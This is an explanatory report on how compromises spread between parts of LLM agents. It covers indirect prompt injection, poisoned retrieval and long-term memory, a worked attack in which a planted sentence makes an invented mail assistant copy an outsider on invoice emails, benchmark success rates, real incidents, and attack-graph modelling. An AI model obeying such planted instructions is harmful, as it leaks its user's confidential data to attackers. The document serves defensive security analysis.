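# Modelling how a compromise spreads between the parts of an LLM agent

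## What is an LLM agent made of, and how can a flaw in one part reach another?

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM) in which the model's output can trigger actions, such as a database search, a file edit or an email. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison thought engineers had more or less settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an ordinary software function that the model can request by name. Many agents can also search a collection of documents and keep a memory that outlasts a single conversation.

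These parts pass text to one another, so an attacker who controls the text in one can sometimes cause another to take a harmful action. Modelling that spread means writing down the components, the links between them, and the conditions under which a compromise crosses each link. A component is any separable part of the agent: the model with its context, the document store, the memory, a tool, or another agent. Engineers built such models for computer networks, conventional programs and aircraft long before LLM agents existed, and researchers have since applied three of their methods to LLM agents.

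### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a loop that fits most current agents. The program around the model keeps a conversation history, a list of messages that each carry a tag for their origin: developer, user, model or tool. Each pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The program turns the history into one long string and feeds it to the model, together with descriptions of the available tools. All the text the model receives at this point is its context.
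2. The model generates more text. This is either an answer for the user or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with.
3. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool.
4. The program appends the result to the history and starts again from the top. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a call.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program carries out the call. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defences for running agents, calls this program the "harness". Every call the model writes has to pass through the harness, which makes it the obvious place for a check. In step 4, the tool result goes into the same string as the user's request and stays there, so a web page the agent fetched on its second pass can still affect what the model does on its ninth.

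Retrieval is one way outside text gets into that string. Dehghantanha (2026) explains in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, that a retriever converts the query into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning), uses an index to find the passages whose vectors are closest, and appends them to the context. Closeness doesn't depend on who wrote a passage, so unless the builder adds a separate check on authorship, an attacker who can write to the collection mostly needs to write about the right subject to get a passage retrieved.

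Agents have long-term memory because an LLM alone retains nothing between sessions. *MemLineage* (2026) separates the store from the recall step, which picks a few entries to put into the next prompt. Both the harness and the agent can write to the store. Designs otherwise vary a good deal. In the test bed that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built for *MemoryDojo*, the system recalls memories before each session and writes new ones after it. The assistant that Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *After the Attacker Leaves* edits its own memory file during a session. At the start of every later session, the harness gives the model the whole file, including any stray sentence, in a privileged position alongside the developer's instructions.

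### Indirect prompt injection, sources and sinks

In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a document or an email, and the model then follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who has no access to the scoring system but hides text in a CV that an LLM will score. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, he warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, because a database engine handles them differently. An LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and that text has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to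 prioritize the real instructions, or mark outside text as data. David C expects such measures to lower the odds of an attack but doubts that anything will remove the weakness.

He prefers to think of the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory. A user without that permission named the company's billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file. An agent that reads a stranger's document while it has access to its user's mailbox is in much the same position.

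*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) applies the program analysis terms "source" and "sink" to the two ends of such a path in an agent. A source is a point where content an attacker could control enters the agent, for example through a web search or an incoming email. A sink is a tool call that can cause harm, such as sending mail or running code. Whether a tool counts as either depends on the deployment. For example, a search over documents that only the user can edit is a much less worrying source than a search over the public web.

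### The mail assistant

The running example below is an invented agent called the mail assistant. It works for one employee of a company, the user, and has four tools.

| Tool | What it does | Role in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| search_docs | Returns passages from a shared document store that some outsiders can edit | Source |
| save_note | Writes a short note to long-term memory | Carries content into later sessions |
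| recall_notes | Returns saved notes that bear on the current request | Source, when a note derives from outside content |
| send_email | Sends a message from the user's account | Sink |

The attacker is an outsider, say someone at a supplier, with permission to edit one shared document. This person cannot see the user's mail or the model's context, cannot write to the memory directly, and cannot change any of the tools. The attack then runs as follows:

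1. The outsider adds a sentence to a document about billing. It is an instruction to copy a certain outside address on any mail about invoices.
2. The user asks the assistant about the supplier's payment terms. The model calls search_docs, and the passage enters the context with the added sentence in it.
3. The model answers the question correctly. It also calls save_note to keep a summary of the billing arrangements, and the summary includes the planted instruction, reworded so that it looks like a habit of the company.
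4. The session ends and its context disappears. The outsider can now delete the sentence from the document without affecting the note.
5. Days later the user asks the assistant to mail an overview of invoices to the accountant. The model calls recall_notes and gets the summary back.
6. The model calls send_email with two recipients, the accountant and the outsider's address.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email misrepresents the user's wishes about forwarding invoices. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the instruction as a preference can leak every later invoice too. How often the whole chain succeeds varies widely with the model and the memory system.

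Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had written 50 distinct prompts to plant entries in assistants' memories. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with the prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This is milder than the mail assistant's case. The text arrived through a link instead of a shared document, the aim was promotion, and Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied by platform and over time. In both cases, though, once an entry is in memory, the assistant treats it as the user's preference.

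### Three ways for untrusted content to reach an action

The simplest way for a flaw to spread is by copying. The agent copies the outsider's address from the document into the note, and from the note into the recipient field, so anyone who compares the email with the document will find the address in both. If the model had paraphrased a paragraph of the document in the body of the email, the content would still be there, but it would be harder to trace because no string of words would match. Cai and colleagues classify both copying and paraphrasing as explicit content propagation.

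Implicit influence leaves no copied text to compare with the source. Suppose the planted sentence had been an instruction to send invoice overviews immediately, without showing the user a draft. The user asks the model to prepare an overview for the accountant, expecting to check it first, but the model calls send_email straight away. The recipient is right, the figures are the user's own, and no word of the email comes from the document. The document changed which action the model took. To detect this, an analyst has to ask what the model would have done without the document.

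In practice the two overlap. Cai and colleagues illustrate implicit influence with a poisoned search result that causes an agent to send its research to a collection address instead of running code locally. The search result changed the agent's choice of tool, but the agent also copied the collection address from it into the tool call, so a plain text match would have detected part of the influence. Many real attacks will probably combine the two in this way, since an attacker who wants to receive data has to name a destination somewhere.

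In delayed reuse, a compromise travels through content that the agent stores and retrieves later. The mail assistant's second session involves only a note that the assistant wrote itself, with no shared document or outsider. An investigator with only that session's log could trace the extra recipient to recall_notes but no further. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, catalogued 34 distinct attacks that depend on poisoning a memory or a retrieval store, and 31 of them take effect only when the agent later retrieves the content. These attacks are described in the literature, so the count is weak evidence of how common they are in practice. The delay can also end without a user's request, as in the scheduled tasks that Xu and colleagues tested, where a timer starts the agent and it carries out whatever instructions it saved earlier, with nobody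 watching.

Delayed reuse concerns the route, so it can combine with either of the other two. The six steps above are an example of delayed copying. If the note had contained the instruction to skip drafts, they would have been an example of delayed implicit influence, which is about the hardest case to reconstruct afterwards.

### How the whole can fail when every part works

The broken part of the mail assistant is hard to identify because the search, the memory and the mail tool would each pass a test on their own. The search returned the most relevant passage. The memory stored a note and returned it when it was relevant. The mail tool sent a well-formed message to a valid address, from an account it had permission to use.

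Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a hazard analysis method, starts from the premise that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, none of which may have failed. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs deployed on schedule during the descent, the footpad sensors picked up a vibration within their design limits and sent a brief signal, as required, and the computer responded as specified by shutting down the engines. The lander then fell and hit the surface at about 80 km/h. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), many losses today still result from component failures, but losses from interactions between parts that all work as designed are growing in number and importance.

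It is partly fair to say that the model failed, since a good assistant would have ignored the planted sentence, and some models resist such instructions far better than others. But the lander's computer had a specification that an engineer could have found fault with, and the model has nothing comparable for the sentence in the billing document. Shared documents sometimes contain company rules that the user wants the assistant to follow, and a rule about whom to copy on invoices is plausible. The sentence is illegitimate because of who wrote it, and that information may be gone by the time the text reaches the model.

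The failure can also happen without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. The user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting and notifies the colleague, but the notification mentions the appointment. The private text entered the agent's context through one legitimate tool and left through another.

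### What a model of the spread should answer

A useful model has to show which sinks a given source can reach, and by what routes. In the mail assistant, the shared document can reach send_email either during the session in which the model reads it or later through a note. With only four tools, a person can work out these routes by eye, but this is harder for an agent that has forty tools and exchanges messages with a second agent.

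It should also give some idea of how likely each route is. Xu and colleagues split the probability of a delayed attack into two factors:

Pr(success) = Pr(plant) × Pr(trigger | plant)

Here "plant" means that the agent stores the instruction, and "trigger" means that it later acts on it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the mail assistant saves the instruction in 20% of attempts and, once it is saved, adds the extra recipient to half of all invoice emails. The chance that the first such email leaks is then 10%. If each email were an independent draw, the chance of at least one leak over five emails would be 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%, close to the 20% chance of planting. The draws are unlikely to be independent, because the same note comes back each time, so the true figure would lie between 10% and 19%. A rate measured on a single email can therefore understate the effect of a stored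 instruction over a month.

Finally, the model should show where one change would break the chain. A filter that strips instructions from notes before save_note stores them would, if it works, close the route through memory but leave the route within a single session open. Requiring the user's approval for any recipient the user did not name would block the extra address on both routes. It would not stop the assistant from sending the accountant an unchecked draft, because the user did name the accountant. The main practical reason to have a model is that choosing between such changes by intuition is easy to get wrong.

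Three families of methods model how a compromise spreads in different ways. An attack graph links each step an attacker can take to the conditions it needs and creates. For the mail assistant, the graph would contain a path from edit rights on the document to an email with an extra recipient, and the analyst would look for the links whose removal cuts every such path.

Information-flow control labels data with how far it can be trusted and who may see it, and enforces rules about which data may influence or reach which actions. Taint tracking follows marked data from its source through every later use. With it, the harness could mark the document as untrusted, carry the mark over to the note, and block the resulting email.

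System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson's handbook, treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst would start from the loss, here an outsider obtaining confidential invoices, and work out when a send_email command is unsafe, whether or not anyone planted malicious content.

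## How often does poisoned retrieval or memory end in a harmful action?

The attack on the mail assistant has four stages that researchers can measure separately: the search returns the poisoned passage, the agent stores something derived from it, a later session recalls the entry, and the model acts on it. In our made-up figures, the assistant saved the instruction in 20% of attempts and then acted on it half the time. In actual measurements, many agents store nearly everything they read but act on a recalled entry less than half the time.

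Few studies cover all four stages, and some use the same name for different quantities. "Attack success rate" can mean how often the agent stored the poisoned text or how often it did something harmful.

### Stored, recalled, acted on

The newest benchmark, published by Yang and colleagues in November 2026, most clearly separates storing and recalling poison from acting on it. They appended one poisoned text to a tool result in an agent's first task, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace chat, with no further action by the attacker. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna and was tested with each of five open-source memory systems on 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. An LLM judge decided whether stored and recalled entries still contained the poison, counting reworded and partial versions. "Acted on" means that the agent carried out the attacker's objective.

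| Memory system | Stored | Recalled (share of later tasks) | Acted on (share of tasks with a recall) | Acted on (share of later tasks) | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
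| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The systems differ most in recall. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the poisoned text word for word, but its search returns only facts about how things are related, and those facts didn't include the text. Mem0 loses some of the poisoned content earlier, probably because it uses an LLM to extract facts before saving anything.

Once the poison was back in the context, the agent acted on it about a quarter of the time in four of the five systems. That rate depends heavily on the wording of the attack, so it isn't a property of the model alone. When Yang and colleagues had another LLM refine the text against each memory system, the rate rose to 47% for A-MEM and 64% for Letta, while the rates of storage and recall changed much less. The refined texts also strongly affected three models that the optimizer had never targeted.

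The table also doesn't show when the agent obeyed the instruction. With A-MEM, it obeyed in the session where it first read the instruction in 25.3% of runs, and in a later session in 45.7%. So in at least a fifth of runs, the agent ignored the instruction at first and followed it later. A test that stops after one session would count those runs as safe. With Letta, the attack affected 15.3% of later tasks but only 16.7% of runs, which suggests that in each run it either failed completely or affected most of the later tasks.

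A fuller memory helps the defender. In a variant with tasks from all four domains, the researchers first loaded around 50 harmless conversations into memory. With Letta, the share of later tasks in which the agent recalled the poison fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never acted on it. With Memora, which held up worst, the agent acted on the poison in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45.2% of runs.

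### Why agents differ in what they store and recall

Storage should be less certain in the mail assistant than in those five systems, because the assistant saves a note only if the model decides to, while they write to memory after every session.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared two agents that differ in this way, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Their 3,240 test cases cover six kinds of attack, with the poison in web pages, emails, files and similar material. After each task, they checked whether the malicious instruction was in memory. Then they opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent's response reflected the instruction, counting only cases where the instruction had reached memory. They call the resulting figure a retrieval success rate, but it combines recall and action, so their data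 cannot show whether an attack failed at recall or at action.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction stored | 34.3% | 66.7% |
| Later response reflects it, once stored | 17.4% | 64.7% |

The second rate is conditional on the first, so we can multiply the two for each kind of attack. The products average about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. Hermes saves more readily, and it puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the model calls a search tool. The mail assistant is closer to OpenClaw in both respects.

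A high rate at one stage doesn't imply a high rate at the next. OpenClaw stored 67.9% of the instructions that waited for a routine "yes" from the user, but only 13.8% of those stored affected a later session. For direct requests to remember something, the figures were 18.3% and 44.2%. Overall, 8% or 9% of each kind of attack affected a later session. One weakness of the study is that in the email, chat and web cases, the researchers pasted the poisoned text next to the user's request and labelled it untrusted. A real agent would have fetched the text itself, often without such a label.

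Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an office agent much like the mail assistant, which handles email and calendar invitations. In their main example, an outsider writes that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later sends the attacker a message that the user meant for the colleague. They ran 16 scenarios five times each, on five memory designs and four models. Agents stored the poisoned content in about 98% of attempts. Agents then recalled it in about 94% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in as few as 57% with the weaker pairings. Once recalled, it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

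That is more than twice the one-in-four rate that Yang and colleagues found, and I think much of the difference comes from the choice of test request.

 

Torres and colleagues asked for exactly the kind of email the attacker had planned for, and the agent's memory held only one simulated working week. The other benchmark counts every later task in which the agent retrieved the poison, including many where the instruction had little to do with the request. For the mail assistant, 60% is therefore a better estimate for the first invoice email after the attack, and a quarter is a better estimate for a mixed week of work. Memory design also mattered. The most resistant agent, ExpeL, stores examples of past action sequences instead of facts, and the poison changed its behaviour in 28% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

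### Results for a single stage

These three studies placed the poison in something the agent would read anyway, so none of them measured the first stage, the chance that a search over a large shared collection returns the poisoned passage.

The nearest evidence comes from *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), which poisoned the stored experiences of MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, a data analysis agent, running on GPT-4o. The store held 110 records of supposedly successful past work, 10 of which recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. The retriever combined results from two searches, one by shared words and one by similar meaning, so a poisoned record needed to rank well in only one.

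GPT-4o is an old model, but this result depends mainly on the search index, so it is probably less outdated than the others. The sample is tiny, and the researchers wrote both the records and the requests. They say the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts but not how often, so the 47.9% figure measures only recall.

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), 46.8% of the attacks submitted against an email assistant got past the filter but triggered no tool call. Attacks rarely failed after triggering a call (0.71% had the wrong content and 0.27% the wrong destination). Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether the model makes the call.

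That step is also hard to predict. A classifier that predicted from the text alone whether an attack would trigger a call scored 0.39 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and only 0.05 when tested on attacks from a different phase. Predicting whether a call would go to the attacker's chosen destination was much easier, with a score of 0.94 on attacks from a different phase. An analyst who reads the planted sentence in the billing document is therefore unlikely to guess its chance of success well, and would get a better estimate by running the agent on it many times.

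### End-to-end rates and the role of architecture

In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues report only end-to-end rates, but unlike the other studies, theirs isolates the effect of agent design. They ran eight designs on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and applied 14 classes of attack over many turns while the agents worked on 91 research questions. Each agent had the same task prompts and, as far as possible, the same tools, search system and budgets.

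The outcome they counted is a "security break", which covers five things:

- a call to a tool the agent was not allowed to use
- a tool call with unsafe arguments
- an action on the authority of someone who had none
- corruption of the agent's memory or goals
- a wrong answer that the log traces back to the attack

The average break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. Since the model was the same throughout, the gap must come from the program around it. Puppala and colleagues found higher rates in designs with broader tool access, more retries, or weaker separation between planning, memory and tools. These features vary together across the eight designs, so we cannot tell from the ranking alone which of them matters. In a more direct test on two of the agents, turning off lasting memory writes reduced breaks from poisoned retrieval and from manipulated plans by up to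 35%.

Poisoned retrieval, meaning hostile passages inside otherwise relevant documents, had an average break rate of 0.47. Looser settings for tools and budgets raised that rate by less than 0.10, but they raised the rate for attacks that run up the user's bill from 0.58 to 0.81. So tighter budgets would probably do little to protect the mail assistant from poisoned retrieval.

The 0.47 measures breaks, which include cases where an agent writes a hostile instruction into its memory and never uses it, so it is not a rate of harmful actions. Across all attack classes, only 24% of breaks were forbidden or unsafe tool calls. The published figures don't divide the 0.47 into retrieval, storage and action, so a path model cannot take its stage probabilities from this study.

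The paper's results are also inconsistent. It marks all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which by its own rule requires a break rate of at least 0.30, yet it gives an average below 0.20 for that class. The order of the designs is more reliable than the exact values, because a smaller check with a second model gave the same order, and the values come from a model that is now well out of date.

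At the other extreme, *AgentKillChain* (O'Connor, 2026) found almost no successful attacks. O'Connor ran 40 scenarios once each on 45 models, for a total of 1,800 runs, using one simple assistant with simulated tools. Fixed rules flagged unsafe behaviour in 1.39% of runs. The highest rate for any group of scenarios was 7.1%, in the group where hostile text tries to persuade the model to make a dangerous tool call. The scenarios that planted something in memory for later use produced no flags in 225 runs, but some of those runs covered only the planting or the waiting period, so the models had fewer than 225 chances to act.

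GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no flagged runs in this benchmark, but they were the most vulnerable of the four models that Torres and colleagues tested. Since the models are the same, the difference must come from the attacks, the agents or the scoring. O'Connor used short, blunt, publicly available attack texts and a plain text buffer as memory, and he warns against treating the zero rate as evidence that long-term memory is safe. Similarly, in Torres and colleagues' agents, a standard injection text from an older benchmark failed almost every time against most of the memory designs, while custom-written, polite false statements usually worked. A low success rate for stock attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who knows how the company handles invoices.

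### Demonstrations and incidents

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, follows one attack through every stage on a commercial platform. The researchers built a travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents with the model Nova Premier, left the platform's default prompts in place and did not switch on its optional guardrails. The attack crossed these components:

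1. The user gives the chatbot a link, and its web tool fetches a page with hidden instructions.
2. The chatbot answers normally. The instructions target the separate step that summarizes each session for memory.
3. The summary, now including the instructions, goes into long-term memory.
4. In a later session, the platform loads the summary into the agent's instructions.
5. The agent sends the user's conversation to the attacker through the same web tool.

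The web tool is both source and sink in this chain, so a map of the agent that gives each tool a single role would miss the route. Unit 42 showed that the chain can work but didn't report how often it does. Amazon replied that its guardrails protect effectively against it when the setting against prompt attacks is turned on.

The best documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, an exploit that security researchers developed against Microsoft 365 Copilot. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks it down by component. A hostile email sits in the mailbox, retrieval brings it into the model's context, the model extracts secrets, and the data leaves through a Microsoft Teams proxy. This route is nearly the same as the mail assistant's, except that the mailbox replaces the document store and no separate memory is needed. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 report of a case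 with real victims, in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's support chatbot into granting them access. That compromise involved fewer parts, passing from the model to an account tool without poisoned documents or memory.

Documented attacks with longer chains are no longer unusual. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents involving production systems and found at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more of seven stages, which run from first access to final harm. These cases don't give a success rate because the number of failed attempts is unknown. Estimating one from stage rates measured in separate experiments is also risky. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that evidence for every step does not show that the whole path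 occurs or that the probabilities stay the same once the steps are combined.

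## How does an attack graph trace a path from a poisoned document to a harmful action?

Stage rates are useful only if the analyst already knows which stages make up a path. An analyst can find the paths, by hand or with a program, by building an attack graph, which links each step an attacker can take to the conditions it needs and creates. Whether this method works on anything larger than a toy example depends on what each node in the graph represents.

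### Trees, states and conditions

The simplest version is the attack tree, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the root, with subgoals below it. Some goals require achieving all of the subgoals directly below them, while others require only one.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tree for a deployment much like the mail assistant. A solo developer uses the personal agent OpenClaw to help run a booking platform, and customers write to it by email. The root of the tree is a malicious customer stealing other customers' records. For this to happen, a support email has to redirect the agent, and the data has to get out. The data can get out through a shell command, an email, or a web address in a chat message that the chat program fetches automatically. Putting the shell in a sandbox without network access left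 the risk at the highest rating, because the data could still get out through email and chat. The rating fell to moderate only with two further controls, a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on web addresses in the agent's messages. These ratings are expert judgements, so they illustrate how the tree works but don't measure how often the attack succeeds.

A tree includes only the branches someone has thought of, and Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the threat catalogues consulted. The same limit applies to the causal threat graph that Dehghantanha sketches, in which one branch runs from a hostile document in an index, through retrieval, to an unsafe action.

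A program can search for paths instead. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* describes a toolkit from the early 2000s that builds a state graph. Each node is a snapshot of the whole network, including the services and the attacker's privileges on every machine, and each arrow is one action. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, finds every sequence of actions from the analyst's list that ends in a forbidden state.

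The number of snapshots can become unmanageable, because a system with *n* yes-or-no conditions has up to 2ⁿ states. An agent with forty tools, each either under the attacker's influence or not, can have about a trillion. Many of the paths differ only in the order of unrelated steps. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran Sheyner's tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

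Ou and colleagues proposed the logical attack graph, in which a node stands for a single condition, such as "the attacker can run code on the file server". Forty conditions need forty nodes, plus one for each way a condition can come about. The arrows mark what depends on what, so the graph shows why an attack is possible instead of listing every order in which it could happen. Its size grows at most with the square of the number of machines, and the team generated graphs for 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

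This saving depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses anything already gained. Under this assumption, the order of independent steps doesn't matter, and the program needs to establish each condition only once. The assumption suits a hacker who has taken over a server, but it fits an agent less well because a context disappears when the session ends and a memory entry can expire.

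### MulVAL

Most work on logical attack graphs uses MulVAL, an open-source tool that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) built for company networks. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) found 938 publications that mention the tool, 38 of which added their own rules. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) extended it to attacks on components used in other software.

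MulVAL's input consists of facts and interaction rules. A fact is a statement about the system, for example that the web server runs a program with a known flaw. An interaction rule is a Horn clause, which has one conclusion, here an attack step, and a list of conditions that must all hold for that step to be possible. The analyst writes a separate rule for each way to reach the same conclusion. Under one of MulVAL's rules, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a remotely exploitable flaw, the program listens on a network port, and the attacker can reach that port. Under another, an attacker who can run code on one machine can reach whatever that machine can reach. Each rule's conclusion is a condition of the other, so a few general rules produce long chains of attack steps.

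The program applies the rules to the facts, adds any new facts that follow, and repeats until there are none left to add. It always stops, because the number of facts it can derive is finite and it never withdraws one. In practice, MulVAL works backwards from a question and stores each answer for reuse, but it reaches the same conclusions. A record of every successful rule application becomes the graph.

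In Ou and colleagues' design, the rules describe general methods of attack, and scanners and public databases supply the specific flaws as facts, so the rules seldom have to change even though new flaws appear every day. On a small network with 700 users, the tool found four flaws on the workstations, only one of which let an outsider reach users' files. The administrators patched that one and could leave the other three, which only a trusted local user could exploit, to avoid a restart.

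### The mail assistant in six facts and four rules

The same notation can describe the mail assistant. Suppose the user asks about payment terms on Monday and wants the invoice overview sent on Friday.

| No. | Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | can_edit(outsider, billing_doc) | The outsider can edit the billing document |
| 2 | search_returns(monday, billing_doc) | Monday's search returns that document |
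| 3 | saves_note(monday) | The assistant saves a note on Monday |
| 4 | recalls_notes(friday) | The assistant recalls its notes on Friday |
| 5 | obeys(model) | The model follows instructions it finds in content |
| 6 | unchecked(send_email) | The mail tool accepts recipients the user never named |

In the rules, the sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any session (S) or document (D).

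```
R1  exposed(S) :- can_edit(outsider, D), search_returns(S, D).
R2  poisoned_note :- exposed(S), saves_note(S).
R3  exposed(S) :- poisoned_note, recalls_notes(S).
R4  harmful_email(S) :- exposed(S), obeys(model), unchecked(send_email).
```

Here exposed(S) means that the planted instruction is somewhere in the model's context during session S, in its original wording or another. R4 assumes that the user might ask for an invoice email in any session. The derivation takes four passes:

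| Pass | New conclusion | Rule | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exposed(monday) | R1 | Facts 1 and 2 |
| 2 | poisoned_note | R2 | exposed(monday), fact 3 |
| 2 | harmful_email(monday) | R4 | exposed(monday), facts 5 and 6 |
| 3 | exposed(friday) | R3 | poisoned_note, fact 4 |
| 4 | harmful_email(friday) | R4 | exposed(friday), facts 5 and 6 |

A fifth pass adds nothing, so the program stops. It has found the delayed attack and a quicker one on Monday, which isn't in the original story but follows from the same facts.

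The attack graph shows only what is possible. It treats fact 5 as true, although in the experiments above agents often ignored the poison they recalled. R2 counts every note saved in an exposed session as poisoned, although the model might leave the planted sentence out.

Without the session names, R3 could only derive that the model is exposed, which R1 had already established. The route through memory would then look like a loop back to the start. Such loops are common in network graphs, and Ou and colleagues recommend removing any edge that contributes to no valid derivation. For the mail assistant, that would remove the route through memory, which is the one an analyst most needs to see.

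However, the program treats the days as names and ignores their order. If the analyst added that the assistant had recalled its notes on the Sunday before the attack, the program would derive from R3 that the model was exposed on Sunday, a day before the note existed. To prevent this, the analyst would need to add facts about which session came first and another condition to R3. A similar error occurs if the note expires on Thursday. The program still derives Friday's email because it never withdraws poisoned_note.

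### Finding the smallest cuts

A cut set is a set of facts whose removal makes the goal impossible to derive. Friday's email depends on all six facts, so removing any one of them prevents it. Monday's email depends only on facts 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the company has to remove one of those four to prevent both emails with a single change. Switching off memory removes facts 3 and 4, which prevents Friday's email but not Monday's.

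The four facts matter equally in the logic, but they are not equally easy to remove in practice. The supplier may need to edit the document (fact 1), and the user needs the search to find it (fact 2). No known training method makes a model reliably ignore planted instructions (fact 5). Fact 6 is the one the company can remove, by requiring approval for any recipient the user didn't name. Van hamme and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about OpenClaw. The risk of injection stayed high whatever they did because the agent has to read customers' emails, and the useful controls were on its outbound channels.

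Cuts are harder to find when an attack has more than one route. Suppose the outsider can also edit a price list that Monday's search returns. Removing fact 5 or fact 6 alone still stops the attack, but locking the billing document is no longer enough. If the company keeps both facts, it has to withdraw the outsider's edit rights to each document or take that document out of the search, which gives four possible pairs of changes. In general, the smallest cut is the smallest set that includes at least one fact from every route. Finding it is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Sheyner and Wing therefore use a standard approximation.

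Their example shows why guessing which action to remove is a poor substitute for the algorithm. The full state graph had 362 states. Removing one of the attacker's actions cut it to 213, and removing another cut it to 66, but the attacker still had a way through. The algorithm found that removing one action, a port scan through a badly configured web proxy, empties the graph.

An agent's memory can keep an attack going after its entry point is closed, a problem network administrators rarely face. If the company discovers the planted sentence on Wednesday, withdraws the outsider's edit rights and runs the analysis again, Fact 1 is gone and the program no longer derives the harmful email. But the note is already in memory, so Friday's email will still go to the outsider.

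The remedy is to enter poisoned_note as a fact. This is an old use of MulVAL. Ou and colleagues added invented flaws to the facts to test whether a network would survive a flaw nobody had discovered yet. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of program, testing every possible single flaw took 12 seconds and testing every pair took 273 seconds. If we assume the mail assistant already has a poisoned note, facts 1 and 2 become irrelevant to Friday's email. The company then has to delete the note, stop the assistant from recalling it, or remove fact 5 or 6.

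### ATAG's language for agents

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications in which several LLM agents pass work to one another. An analyst describes the application with these facts:

| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| inputAgent, outputAgent | Which agent receives the user's request, and which one delivers the result |
| execCode | A tool that an agent can use |
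| hacl | One agent passes data directly to another, with the type of data and the channel |
| dataFlow | Agents exchange data indirectly, for example through shared storage |
| externalInteraction | An agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or mail server |
| llmEngine | The model an agent runs on |
| vulExists | An attack known to work on that model, with its technique, impact and severity |
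| missingGuardrail | A protection the agent lacks, such as input sanitization |

The channel in a hacl fact can be short-term memory, long-term memory, or a direct link from one agent's output to the next agent's input.

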